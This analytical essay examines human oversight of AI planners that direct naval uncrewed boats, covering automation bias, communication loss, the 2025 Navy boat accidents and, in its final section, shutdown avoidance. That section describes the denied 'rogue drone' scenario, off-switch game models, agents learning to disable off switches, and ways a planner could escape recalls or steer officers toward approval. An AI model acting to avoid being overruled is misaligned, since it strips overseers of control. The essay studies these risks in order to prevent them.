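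The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training to support it. Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, told SpaceNews that the report confirmed the system had performed as designed. That may well be true, but the system was designed for a different kind of war from the one it was used in.

People also made the opposite error in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. More human control would not have helped there. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

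### Do explanations help?

The most obvious remedy is for the planner to show its reasons. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested this with people who directed several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first and a second plan. The agent displayed only the plans at the lowest of three transparency levels. At the middle level it added its reasons, and at the highest it also added the outcomes it expected and how uncertain they were.

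The agent's first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions in each set, because it lacked outside information such as the commander's intent. As the agent showed more information, participants got better at telling good plans from bad ones, accepting more of its right recommendations and rejecting more of its wrong ones. Their workload and response time did not increase.

But the agent was wrong 37.5 percent of the time, so participants had to stay alert. An officer whose planner is wrong once in 50 plans has much less reason to read its explanations carefully. The participants also received the information that the agent lacked, whereas at sea somebody would first have to notice a problem such as fog.

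Later work on IMPACT, a US Air Force research system for managing a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles, suggests the same. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), participants had to defend a base with such a team and an agent's help. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) describes user tests in which people and agents performed better together as the agent became more transparent, and people's trust matched the agent's reliability more closely. But the evidence is limited. DST Group, the research arm of Australia's defence department, counted only five experiments that had varied transparency in this way, including the one by Mercado and colleagues.

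More explanation isn't always better. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues studied people guiding a three-vehicle convoy with help from a route-planning agent that was right about two thirds of the time. One group saw only the agent's recommendations. A second group also saw the reason for each, such as dense fog on the planned route, and a third saw the reason and how old that information was.

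The reasons improved participants' decisions and made them less likely to accept bad recommendations. Adding the report's age undid some of that benefit, although the age should have been useful, since fog reported an hour ago may have cleared. Participants had to work out what the age implied while also watching for threats and answering messages. A planner could state the implication for the officer, for example "this fog report is an hour old, and without it the frigate should search".

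Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that simplistic or very demanding explanations can also increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs made people check the advice independently. An explanation drawn only from the planner's own data doesn't provide an independent check. If nobody has entered the fog, the planner will explain clearly, and accurately according to its data, why the frigate is the best searcher, but the explanation won't account for the fog.

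### Stating confidence

The planner could also state how sure it is. In the aircraft experiment, the software described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds with an adviser described as well tested and 4.6 percent with one described as still in testing. The comparable members of the public responded about equally to both descriptions. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to the cadets.

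The cadets were right to take testing seriously, but doing so couldn't help them in this experiment because the well-tested advisers were wrong as often as the others. A statement of confidence is useful only if it is true. A solver's proof may not hold if the values entered into the solver are wrong.

Confidence ratings for individual recommendations have had mixed results. In one experiment with an automated adviser, people who saw a low rating rejected more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong. They also took longer and felt busier, and the ratings did not improve their decisions overall.

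Agarwal and colleagues suggest using the AI's confidence to decide which cases people should review. In their fact-checking task, the best policy was to let the AI settle the cases in which it was confident and to give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's full prediction. This would save an officer a lot of attention and would suit small route changes. It is riskier for decisions that depend on information the planner lacks. For example, the planner's confidence won't fall in fog unless it receives weather data.

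### Alternative plans, planted errors and delay

Showing a second plan makes it easier for the officer to reject the first, because a replacement is ready. Mercado and colleagues always displayed two plans, as does the DLR cockpit, so we can't tell from either how much the second plan helps. The second plan must also differ enough from the first to be useful. If both send the frigate into the fog, the officer can only choose between two bad plans. Designers could require the planner to produce a second plan that doesn't rely on the first plan's main assumption, for example by searching with a different vessel.

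Training on planted errors addresses a different problem, which is that good software gives people little practice at catching its mistakes. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Trainers can restore some of that variation by slipping faulty plans into exercises. The Patriot crew's lack of practice with false alarms is a good reason to do this, though neither that case nor the cadet study was a direct test of such training.

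Trainers should favor faults that a checking program would miss. A plan that obeys every rule but relies on an infrared camera in fog is a more useful test than one that gives a helicopter too little fuel. Exercises should also include plenty of sound plans, or crews will learn to reject everything unusual. They need enough faults to estimate a crew's detection rate, because a crew that catches 12 of 20 could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent.

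A forced delay gives people time to think, or new information time to arrive. A short delay might have saved the Tornado. In an experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals, people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them wait for it, make their own choice first or ask for it than when the software only explained its advice. They also liked those versions less, which matters because crews find ways around software that annoys them.

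Waiting takes time that a rescue may not have, and a tired officer can spend the delay watching the clock. Babick points out in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* that sailors on watch often work six hours on and six hours off for weeks. Having the officer decide first seems more promising. Before displaying the plan, the software could prompt the officer to choose which vessel to send to look for the yacht. This takes a few seconds, and any difference between the officer's choice and the plan would show the officer which part of the plan to check. It would be impractical for every small change, because an officer overseeing many vehicles has little attention to spare.

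Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use cases from air defence, airliners and Tesla's driver assistance to argue that organisations need to combine training, design and procedures. That seems right, because an explanation helps an officer who has been trained to question it, but neither the explanation nor the training is much use if the procedure allows only ten seconds for review.

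### The Air Force's argument about trust

In 2026 the argument over how far to trust AI became unusually public in the US Air Force. In May, Vice President JD Vance warned graduating Air Force cadets not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). In July, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall took nearly the opposite view, saying that once AI is better than a person at deciding even whom to kill, the military should "let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*).

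At the same event, Kendall also said that operators have to build a basis for trust over time, through simulations and field experience (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Kendall's case for handing over a decision depends on evidence that the AI is better at making it, so the two views are closer than they appear in the headlines.

Companies that sell such systems tend to be more optimistic. On a conference panel in September, Michael Hiatt, the chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, described humans as starting in the loop and ending up outside it. Barrett (2026) reports in *‘It’s not science fiction’* that the panel's argument rested largely on speed, because an attack by many drones leaves only seconds to respond and an enemy may supervise its own AI less closely. This is a serious argument in air defence, but it has little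 force when a planner is deciding which boat should search for a yacht, because taking a minute to review the plan usually does little harm.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey favours narrow uses of AI in which operators have a good idea of what the results should look like and can second-guess them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* quotes him as looking for a "sweet point" between the complexity of the problem, people's ability to connect inputs with outputs, and their trust in the model. Limiting AI to these uses would make review more effective, but it would also exclude some of the problems where people most need help.

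Too little trust is also a problem, because a planner can't improve plans if crews switch it off. The War Zone describes a DARPA test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help. It also quotes a senior Pentagon official as saying that fewer than 50,000 of the department's three million people used AI in their work, though use has probably grown since then.

Much of this debate is about whether crews should trust the planner more or less. A crew that rejects every plan stops all 20 bad ones but also discards 180 good ones, and accepting every plan stops none of the bad ones. Kendall compares the AI with a person but leaves out the AI with a person reviewing its plans. Without review, all 20 bad plans go through. Review with good replacements reduces that to eight, even if the reviewer would plan much worse than the AI. If the planner made only two bad plans,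 the same reviewer might do more harm than good, and Kendall would have a stronger case.

Leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents, according to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026). The services could base those permissions on the record of past reviews for each kind of decision. If crews had rejected 40 proposed changes to patrol lines, and later checks found that 35 were sound, the planner could start making such changes unless an officer vetoed them. Helicopter launches should still need approval if crews had caught several bad ones in the same period.

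## What happens when communications or the controlling ship are lost?

An officer who rejects a plan still has to get that decision to the vehicle. In August 2025, a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, stranded two dozen uncrewed boats off California during a US Navy test and stopped operations for almost an hour. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on internal Navy documents, adds that the service had also struggled in April because controlling several boats and aerial drones at once used so much data. So a fleet can lose its link just by adding vehicles, without an enemy attack or a breakdown.

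### What a bad link does to an override

| | Slow link | No link |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The plan starts late and may be out of date | Nothing new starts |
| Veto | The cancellation may arrive after the change | Every change goes ahead |
| Recall | The vehicle keeps working until the order arrives | The vehicle keeps working |

Vetoes are the most worrying, because a broken link and an officer who agrees both produce silence. If the software on an uncrewed boat gives the officer 60 seconds to veto a change, and messages take 20 seconds each way, the officer has only 20 seconds to decide. That is about as long as the pilots in Heilemann and colleagues' experiment needed to find and correct a mistake with help from software. A satellite signal takes less than a second, but congestion and repeated messages can make the delay much longer.

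A better rule would start the clock only when the boat receives confirmation that the change is on the officer's screen, so that the officer gets the full 60 seconds. If no confirmation comes, the boat keeps its current plan. This means that when the link fails, a change needs the officer's approval, not just the absence of a veto. The boat should never have to wait for a veto period or for approval before steering clear of other vessels.

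Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise at the receiver, so it may block messages in only one direction. If only the boat's receiver is jammed, the officer may see the boat going the wrong way but be unable to stop it. If only the ship's receiver is jammed, a recall may reach the boat but the boat's acknowledgement may not get back. The officer will then send the order again, so orders have to be safe to repeat. Sending "Move ten miles east" twice moves the boat twenty miles, while sending "Go to this position" twice still takes it to the same place.

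Sometimes the link works but the ship keeps radio silence because, as Babick notes, a transmission can act as a beacon for an enemy. An officer may then reasonably hold back a recall that would otherwise be worth sending, since it could expose the ship's crew. The ship can at least announce the silence beforehand ("no messages until two o'clock"), so that the boats don't treat it as a failure before then.

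### What a cut-off vehicle may do

The software on a cut-off boat usually cannot tell whether the frigate is jammed, silent on purpose or sunk, so the staff need to choose a response that is tolerable in all three cases. The boat can hold its position, return, continue the last approved plan, or replan within limits set in advance.

Holding position is often the safest response in open water, but a stopped boat is an obstacle. In May 2025, as the Navy was launching 30 uncrewed boats, they rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and personnel were still towing them ashore at nine the next morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* gives the number idled as "over a dozen". The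 Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned of "potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports that Anduril, which made the software, complained that coverage of its test failures lacked context. None of these accounts gives a lost link as the cause, but boats that stop because they have lost one would create the same hazard.

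Small boats are also hard to see. In August 2024 a motor yacht on Lake Erie ran over a 16-foot uncrewed research boat, which caught in one of the yacht's propellers and did $100,000 of damage (Swanson, 2026, *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding*). US accident investigators found that the research boat was difficult to detect and lacked proper monitoring (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*). A boat that holds its position should show lights and broadcast its location by short-range radio, neither of which needs a satellite. A navy may not want its boats to do this in wartime, which would leave nearby crews at risk of a collision.

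Boats that return to the controlling ship when they lose contact can create danger along the route and at the destination. If several lose their link at once, they may all head back together, through any traffic in the way, towards a position the ship has since left. If the ship has sunk, its crew may be in the water where the boats are heading. A fixed meeting place clear of traffic is a safer destination than the ship. A boat that returns from escort duty also leaves the merchant ship alone.

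If the boat continues its last approved plan, nearby crews who have seen the plan will know what it will do. But the plan may be out of date, and the boat could keep running its search pattern through water that divers have since entered.

Replanning lets the boat respond to what has changed, but it can send the boat somewhere that nearby crews haven't been told about. The boat can also replan when it shouldn't, because it has mistaken the reason for the silence. In the 20-point plan, boat A escorts the merchant ship, the frigate searches for the yacht and boat B watches the strait. If the frigate sinks and the boats continue with their tasks, they score 7 + 5 = 12. If B leaves the strait and takes over the search, they score 7 + 6 = 13. But if the frigate was only keeping radio silence and is still searching, B's move leaves the strait unwatched and (assuming a second searcher adds nothing)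 lowers the total from 20 to 15.

B therefore gains 1 point by moving if the frigate has sunk and loses 5 if it hasn't. Moving is worthwhile only if the chance that the frigate has sunk is more than five in six, and ten minutes of silence will rarely be enough evidence for that.

The staff can also combine responses. B might watch the strait for another 30 minutes, then move out of the shipping lane and hold. When the staff delegate authority in advance, they should specify the permitted tasks, the area, the time limit and anything the boat must not start. Losing contact with the officer is a poor reason to give a boat more authority, so any action that normally needs a person's approval should still need it.

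### What DARPA's CODE aircraft did

The best-known American trial of replanning without a communications link is CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), a DARPA programme that ended in 2019. Before CODE, an uncrewed aircraft that lost communications reverted to its last programmed mission, according to DARPA (2019). CODE's software let a group of aircraft share information and reassign tasks among themselves.

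DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes tests in Arizona in which a human commander gave objectives to up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft for simulated attacks. When the testers cut off communications and satellite navigation, the aircraft retained what DARPA calls "mission plan intent" and continued without live human direction. At the final demonstration, in February 2019, six real aircraft flew with up to 14 simulated ones. DARPA's programme manager said that one operator could now command several aircraft, whereas existing procedures needed at least one operator per aircraft.

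DARPA reports that the aircraft achieved their objectives, but gives no success rate and no comparison with aircraft that followed their last plan. The real aircraft had about a tenth of the speed and performance of those the software was meant for. Neither announcement covers what happened if the commander changed an order while the aircraft were out of reach. CODE is therefore decent evidence that a cut-off group can keep working, and newer software could surely do it better, but it provides very little evidence that people can regain control cleanly.

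### The 2025 boat accidents

Two accidents in Navy tests off California in the summer of 2025 suggest that a good link is not enough. Reuters reported in August that one uncrewed boat had stalled in July and, while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another smashed into it and vaulted over its deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) used video of the collision to identify the stopped boat as a Saronic Corsair and the other as a BlackSea GARC, which appeared to continue on its course. A few weeks earlier, a GARC under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water.

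A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. This anonymous account still seems to be the only public explanation of the collision.

More is known about the capsizing on 23 June. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports the Navy's preliminary finding that the boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but a Navy spokesperson wouldn't say whether a person or a malfunction was responsible. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives the later finding that an operator on the dock had accidentally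 sent a message that disabled the lock keeping the boat out of autonomous mode.

In that mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object, which was impossible while it was roped to a towboat. It sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side until the towboat capsized, then turned back towards the captain in the water. Another captain drove a boat between them, and a third towboat picked up the swimmer. The incident lasted three minutes.

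The communications link worked, but it delivered an order that nobody meant to give. The towboat's captain, who was in the most danger, had no way to take control. A fallback can also be dangerous in circumstances its designers didn't consider, as when a rule to keep 80 metres from everything, which is sensible at sea, is applied to a vessel under tow.

Afterwards, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands of this kind and made the boats display their mode prominently. A stop control that people alongside could use would also help when a boat loses its link, although a navy would have to prevent strangers from using it.

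Reuters reported that the Pentagon had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies supplying the autonomy software. L3Harris told Manson that the operator who made the mistake was not its employee. The Navy kept the GARC and first used it in a live-fire exercise in 2026, according to *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026).

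### How two groups end up with conflicting plans

Suppose the frigate and the two boats start the morning on the 20-point plan.

1. At 9:10, boat B loses contact with the other two vessels.
2. At 9:20, the yacht turns up safe in a harbour. The officer on the frigate cancels the search, but the message doesn't reach B.
3. At 9:25, the frigate's planner, which now counts B as lost, gives the frigate the escort and sends boat A to watch the strait.
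4. At 9:30, B either continues the old plan or replans. If it continues, A and B patrol the same line, each missing from the other's plan. If it replans and counts the frigate as lost, it goes off to look for a yacht that is no longer missing.

Both planners have done their job correctly with the information they had, so testing either one alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

Expiry times on orders limit the damage from lost contact. Suppose B's order to watch the strait ends at 10:00 unless somebody renews it, and B may not start a new task after 15 minutes without contact. B then can't set off for the yacht at 9:30. B must also start leaving the patrol line when the order expires, so the frigate's planner can keep A away until B has had time to clear it. If B has sunk, the strait goes unwatched in the meantime. The clocks have to agree, but even an ordinary quartz clock drifts by only about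 a second a day.

Choosing the expiry time is harder. It sets the longest time a cancelled order can stay in force. With a 15-minute limit, boats would stop work during an outage like the one in August 2025. A two-hour limit would let them keep working, but a boat could spend two hours on a search that the officer had already called off.

When a boat loses contact, only its permissions should lapse. Prohibitions, such as an order to stay out of the shallows, should remain in force. Otherwise, losing the link would lift restrictions on the boat.

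Suppose a crewed patrol ship comes within short-range radio of B at 9:40, and its captain orders B to inspect a capsized dinghy. When B regains contact with the frigate at 9:50, it receives a renewed order to watch the strait. A ranking agreed beforehand might put the frigate's officer above the patrol ship's captain, and both above any planner. But the frigate's officer has not heard about the dinghy and might pull B away from somebody in the water. The ranking should settle who decides, but B should stay with the dinghy until that officer has read the captain's reason for the order. A recall, however, should take effect immediately.

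### Putting the plans back together

When contact returns, the two groups should keep their current tasks and start nothing new while they exchange records. Each side sends its vehicles' positions and fuel levels, along with every order given, changed or withdrawn during the separation. The software applies the withdrawals, removes expired orders and shows the remaining conflicts to the officer with authority over them. The planner computes a new plan only after these steps, and a person should approve it because so much may have changed at once.

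Each withdrawal needs its own record. If the frigate's software only deletes the search from its list, combining that list with B's will restore it, much as a deleted contact can reappear when two phones synchronise. An auction could settle which vessel should search, but it wouldn't detect that the search had been withdrawn either.

Recalls and withdrawals are tiny messages and should go first when the link returns. If two dozen boats reconnect together and begin by sending video, they could overload the link again.

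A log of what each boat did alone is worth keeping after the plans agree, because an investigator will need it if something went wrong. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has considered a similar requirement for autonomous merchant ships. Draft wording in its *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026) would require them to store automatically the time of any fallback response, on board and at the remote operations centre.

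### When the controlling ship is gone

In November 2026 Shephard asked what would happen to the uncrewed vessel in the Theodore Roosevelt's carrier group if the ship controlling it were lost. Outsiders can't answer because the Navy has not said publicly which ship or shore station controls the vessel. Pacific distances make the question more pressing. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, said in October that repeating Ukraine's success with uncrewed systems would be much harder across "5,000nmi of Pacific".

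USS Theodore Roosevelt was the first carrier to get a built-in centre for uncrewed aircraft, which will support the MQ-25A Stingray (Barrett, 2026, *USS Theodore Roosevelt becomes first carrier with built-in Unmanned Air Warfare Center*). Putting the controls on a ship keeps them close to the aircraft, but if that ship is damaged, the aircraft could lose both their deck and the people who direct them.

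Delegating authority in advance reduces the loss. If the boats are authorized to continue their last tasks without the frigate, 12 of the 20 points remain instead of none. The boats still need a person who can overrule them, so the staff should also name a successor.

If the patrol ship takes over after 30 minutes of silence but the frigate was only jammed, two officers might direct the same boats. To prevent this, the frigate should lose its authority after the same 30 minutes, measured by its own clock, and the patrol ship should wait a few minutes longer before giving orders. The frigate's officer then can't assign the boats new work, even if the link comes back, until the patrol ship formally returns control. That officer could be the only person who can see a danger, so the boats should still accept a recall from either officer.

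A shore station can also be the successor. In 2025, engineers at NIWC Atlantic, a US Navy technology centre, tracked an uncrewed boat called Lightfish on an Atlantic crossing from South Carolina to prove that the Navy could command such a boat across the ocean and from one area of responsibility to another. A shore station would survive the loss of the frigate, but it depends on the long-distance link, while a nearby ship can use short-range radio. It therefore makes sense to list both as successors.

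### Does it help to run the AI on board?

Babick, writing for the executive officer of a destroyer, argues that shipboard AI must keep working when the network drops, so it must run locally on ship-approved hardware, without external dependencies. Even in routine steaming, bandwidth is limited and intermittent. Radio silence, satellite position, equipment failure or an enemy can cut it off completely.

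That claim is a little too strong. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Reuters that Starlink's benefits outweigh the risk of an outage because it is cheap and available almost everywhere. A ship could reasonably use a larger model ashore while the link lasts, if a planner on board can take over. Babick's examples are mostly about one ship's maintenance, records and emergency procedures. But the argument is convincing for a planner that crews rely on during an operation.

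When the planner runs on the frigate, the officer can read a plan, reject it and get another without any outside link. The officer still needs a link to send an order to boat B, and the planner still lacks any weather report that didn't arrive. Running planners on board also makes conflicting plans more likely, because a frigate and a patrol ship that each have one can each produce a complete plan while they are out of touch. If their software versions differ, they might produce different plans even from the same data.

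Local software has nearly the opposite effect on oversight aboard an uncrewed boat. With no officer on board to consult, better software lets the boat do more while nobody can overrule it. A boat that can only hold its position will cause limited trouble during an hour without contact, mostly by obstructing other vessels. One that can replan might find the yacht in that hour, or it might leave the strait because of a wrong assumption about the frigate. The staff won't know which happened until the link is restored.

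## Could a planner have reason to avoid being overruled?

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in Britain about a simulated drone that had attacked its operator. The drone's mission was to destroy air-defence sites, but the operator had the final say on each strike. According to the conference summary, the drone killed the operator for getting in the way. When its trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

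The Air Force had never run such a simulation. Air Force Times' *air force officials musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reports that a spokesperson called it a "hypothetical thought experiment" on 2 June, after the story had spread online. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, published a notice saying that Hamilton admitted he misspoke and that the thought experiment came "from outside the military". Hamilton still called the outcome plausible.

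The scenario's plausibility depends on what the drone may do when it receives no orders. Destroying the tower raises its score only if it can strike without a reply. If it needs approval for each strike, cutting the link prevents it from scoring. The summary is unclear on this point, since the operator's job was to authorise strikes, yet cutting off the operator apparently let the drone carry on.

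### The argument behind the story

If a system's score falls when a person stops it, and its available actions affect whether a person stops it, a search for the best score can favour actions that prevent the stop, even if the system has no survival instinct. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's summary, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Even the choice of a patrol line can give a planner reason to avoid being overruled. In the 20-point plan for the frigate and two boats, boat B's watch on the strait contributes 5 points. Suppose a planner has learned that officers recall B one time in five, and that each recall loses those 5 points. The plan's expected score is then 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 19 points. A patrol line beyond radio range uses half a point's worth of extra fuel, but no recall can reach B there, so a plan using that line scores 19.5.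 The planner will choose the distant line, although nobody programmed it to avoid recalls and the officers presumably had good reasons for recalling B.

If the distant line lost 2 points for fuel, the planner would keep B within range. The incentive exists only where some action makes a veto less likely and the benefit outweighs any penalty, a condition Aaron Clark (2026) makes explicit in *The Veto Variable*. The action need not harm anyone. People can formally keep a veto while the system makes them less likely to use it. A planner might do this by sending its notices when the watch is busiest, or by describing its plans in the words officers most often approve.

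### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system does better by leaving its off switch alone. The system can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose a plan and wait for a person to approve it or press the switch. It aims to do what is best for the person, but is unsure what that is.

Suppose a plan is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who judges correctly approves the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to that person is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average. This is 6 points more than acting at once, which is the average loss the person prevents.

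If the person errs at rate e, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This is better than acting as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. Even a rather poor judge is worth asking, because the system has so little information about whether the plan is good.

The advantage of deferring shrinks as plans improve. If only 2 percent of plans are bad, acting is worth 9.4 and deferring is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, so deferring is better only if the person's error rate, e, is below about 4 percent. The reviewer in the earlier example, who missed 40 percent of bad plans, would not be accurate enough. A system that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by deferring, and loses if there is any chance that the person will mistakenly refuse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses other models of human error and also finds that,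 with a fallible person, the system will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Designers can't solve this by making the system doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a system with more doubt than the evidence justifies produces less value. The loss they find is steeper when the system has more options, and a fleet planner has a great many.

### Objections to the game

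The game assumes a system that already aims to benefit the person, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building one is a difficult open problem. A planner that only maximises points from a table would have no reason to treat an officer's veto as information about what the officer values, and the veto would just lower its score.

The original model also rests on the convenient assumption that people err mostly when little is at stake. A tired officer, however, can easily make the worst mistake on the most important plan. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions unrealistic and works out the system's best choice for any pattern of error.

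The case for asking also assumes that asking has no drawbacks. If 2 percent of plans are bad and the judge is perfect, asking gains only 0.4 points. If interrupting a busy officer loses more than that, the system does better by going ahead without asking.

An unreliable radio link can give a planner reason to avoid asking a human, just as an unreliable human judge can. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an AI assistant that may book a hotel worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the channel reverses the user's answer more than about 1.2 percent of the time, the assistant does better by not asking. Neth adds that a system designed to give special weight to the worst case may sometimes avoid information, because information can mislead.

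For a fleet, the most serious objection is that the planner and the officer know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant with some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

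| | Code for old system | Code for new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only on the new system, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So even with a perfectly rational user, a perfectly helpful assistant would bypass the user half the time.

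If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could decide every time and the average would be (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. A planner should therefore show the officer both what it knows and what it proposes. However, Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing only limited communication, sometimes makes the best policy defer less.

### Learning to ignore interruptions

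Another approach is to stop a system from learning from its interruptions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside, so it should work outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for outdoor work falls to 0.5, less than for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

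Whether a planner learns to avoid being overruled depends on how it updates its estimates. Suppose a boat reaches a point where carrying on is worth 10 and being stopped is worth 0, and an officer stops it there half the time. Q-learning, a standard training method, values that point by the best action available there, which gives 10. Sarsa, another standard method, uses the action that followed, including the stops, so its estimate averages 5. If a different route is worth 6, the boat trained with Sarsa takes it and avoids the officer.

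Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted again, and that Sarsa may not. Sarsa can be fixed with a small change, which is to update its estimates with the action it would have chosen instead of the one the person imposed. Both results require the software to treat the interruption as a change to the system's own action. If the software treats it as part of the surroundings, like the weather, even Q-learning will learn to avoid it.

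In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested these methods on a small grid where a supervisor could stop a program unless the program first disabled its off switch. Programs trained with Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa did not disable the switch. Programs trained with ordinary Sarsa learned to disable it, as did those trained with an evolution strategy, which tries many variants of a program and keeps those that score best.

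A second test showed a drawback of ignoring interruptions. The programs could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of their moves became random. The programs that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, because their training methods ignored the random moves as well as the interruptions. A boat trained this way might also fail to avoid damage to its own steering.

The proof also requires the system to keep exploring, so early in training it must sometimes carry on after a person presses the button, with the chance of obeying rising towards certainty. This is acceptable in a simulator but not when a swimmer is nearby. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether designers can easily make policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly towards higher reward, safely interruptible. Developers commonly use methods of this kind to train language models. *Corrigibility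 Transformation* notes that safe interruptibility defines a way of behaving, not a goal that would lead a system to accept interruption.

Vehicles that learn together can learn from each other's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow too closely because that keeps both cars moving, which deters Adam from using a brake that still works.

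Training each car separately with a method that is safe for one vehicle doesn't stop interruptions from affecting what the cars learn. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that removing interrupted experiences from the learning data does, provided the vehicles can detect interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting such records can also introduce bias, so engineers would need to check that a real fleet meets the conditions of the proof.

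### Which planners could do this?

A solver that only assigns vessels to tasks and then stops has no way to keep the officer from overruling it. Thornley makes a similar point about MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't know that people can shut it down and couldn't stop them from doing so. This is another reason to use a narrow tool where one is enough.

Engineers could still create the problem by accident. If they included a forecast of recalls in the solver's score and let the solver choose patrol lines beyond radio range, it would send boat B out of contact to gain half a point. A planner that learns from results can acquire the same incentive without anyone programming it in, if its records count recalled missions as failures.

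A general agent with wide permissions has more ways to act on an incentive to avoid being overruled, since it may be able to send messages, change settings or edit the list of standing overrides. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that some general AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, though clearer instructions often reduced or ended the resistance.

Thorstad doubts that the usual arguments establish a general danger. An agent may have several goals, including respecting what people want, and an order to stop is evidence that carrying on would do harm. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

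This is a good objection for a general agent, which can understand what an order means. It is less reassuring about a narrow planner that learns, because the planner's only information about a recall may be the loss of 5 points. Such a planner would probably have few ways to avoid an override, but its designers have to make sure of this.

### Keeping the override out of reach

The planner should have no control over the override. A separate program, or a switch on the vehicle, should carry out recalls and vetoes. The planner should not have permission to change the standing overrides, the veto window, the alerts or the radio settings. Any plan that takes a boat out of contact should need a person's approval, however well it scores. The planner then gains nothing from a person's silence, but the approval has to come through a channel that the planner can't imitate.

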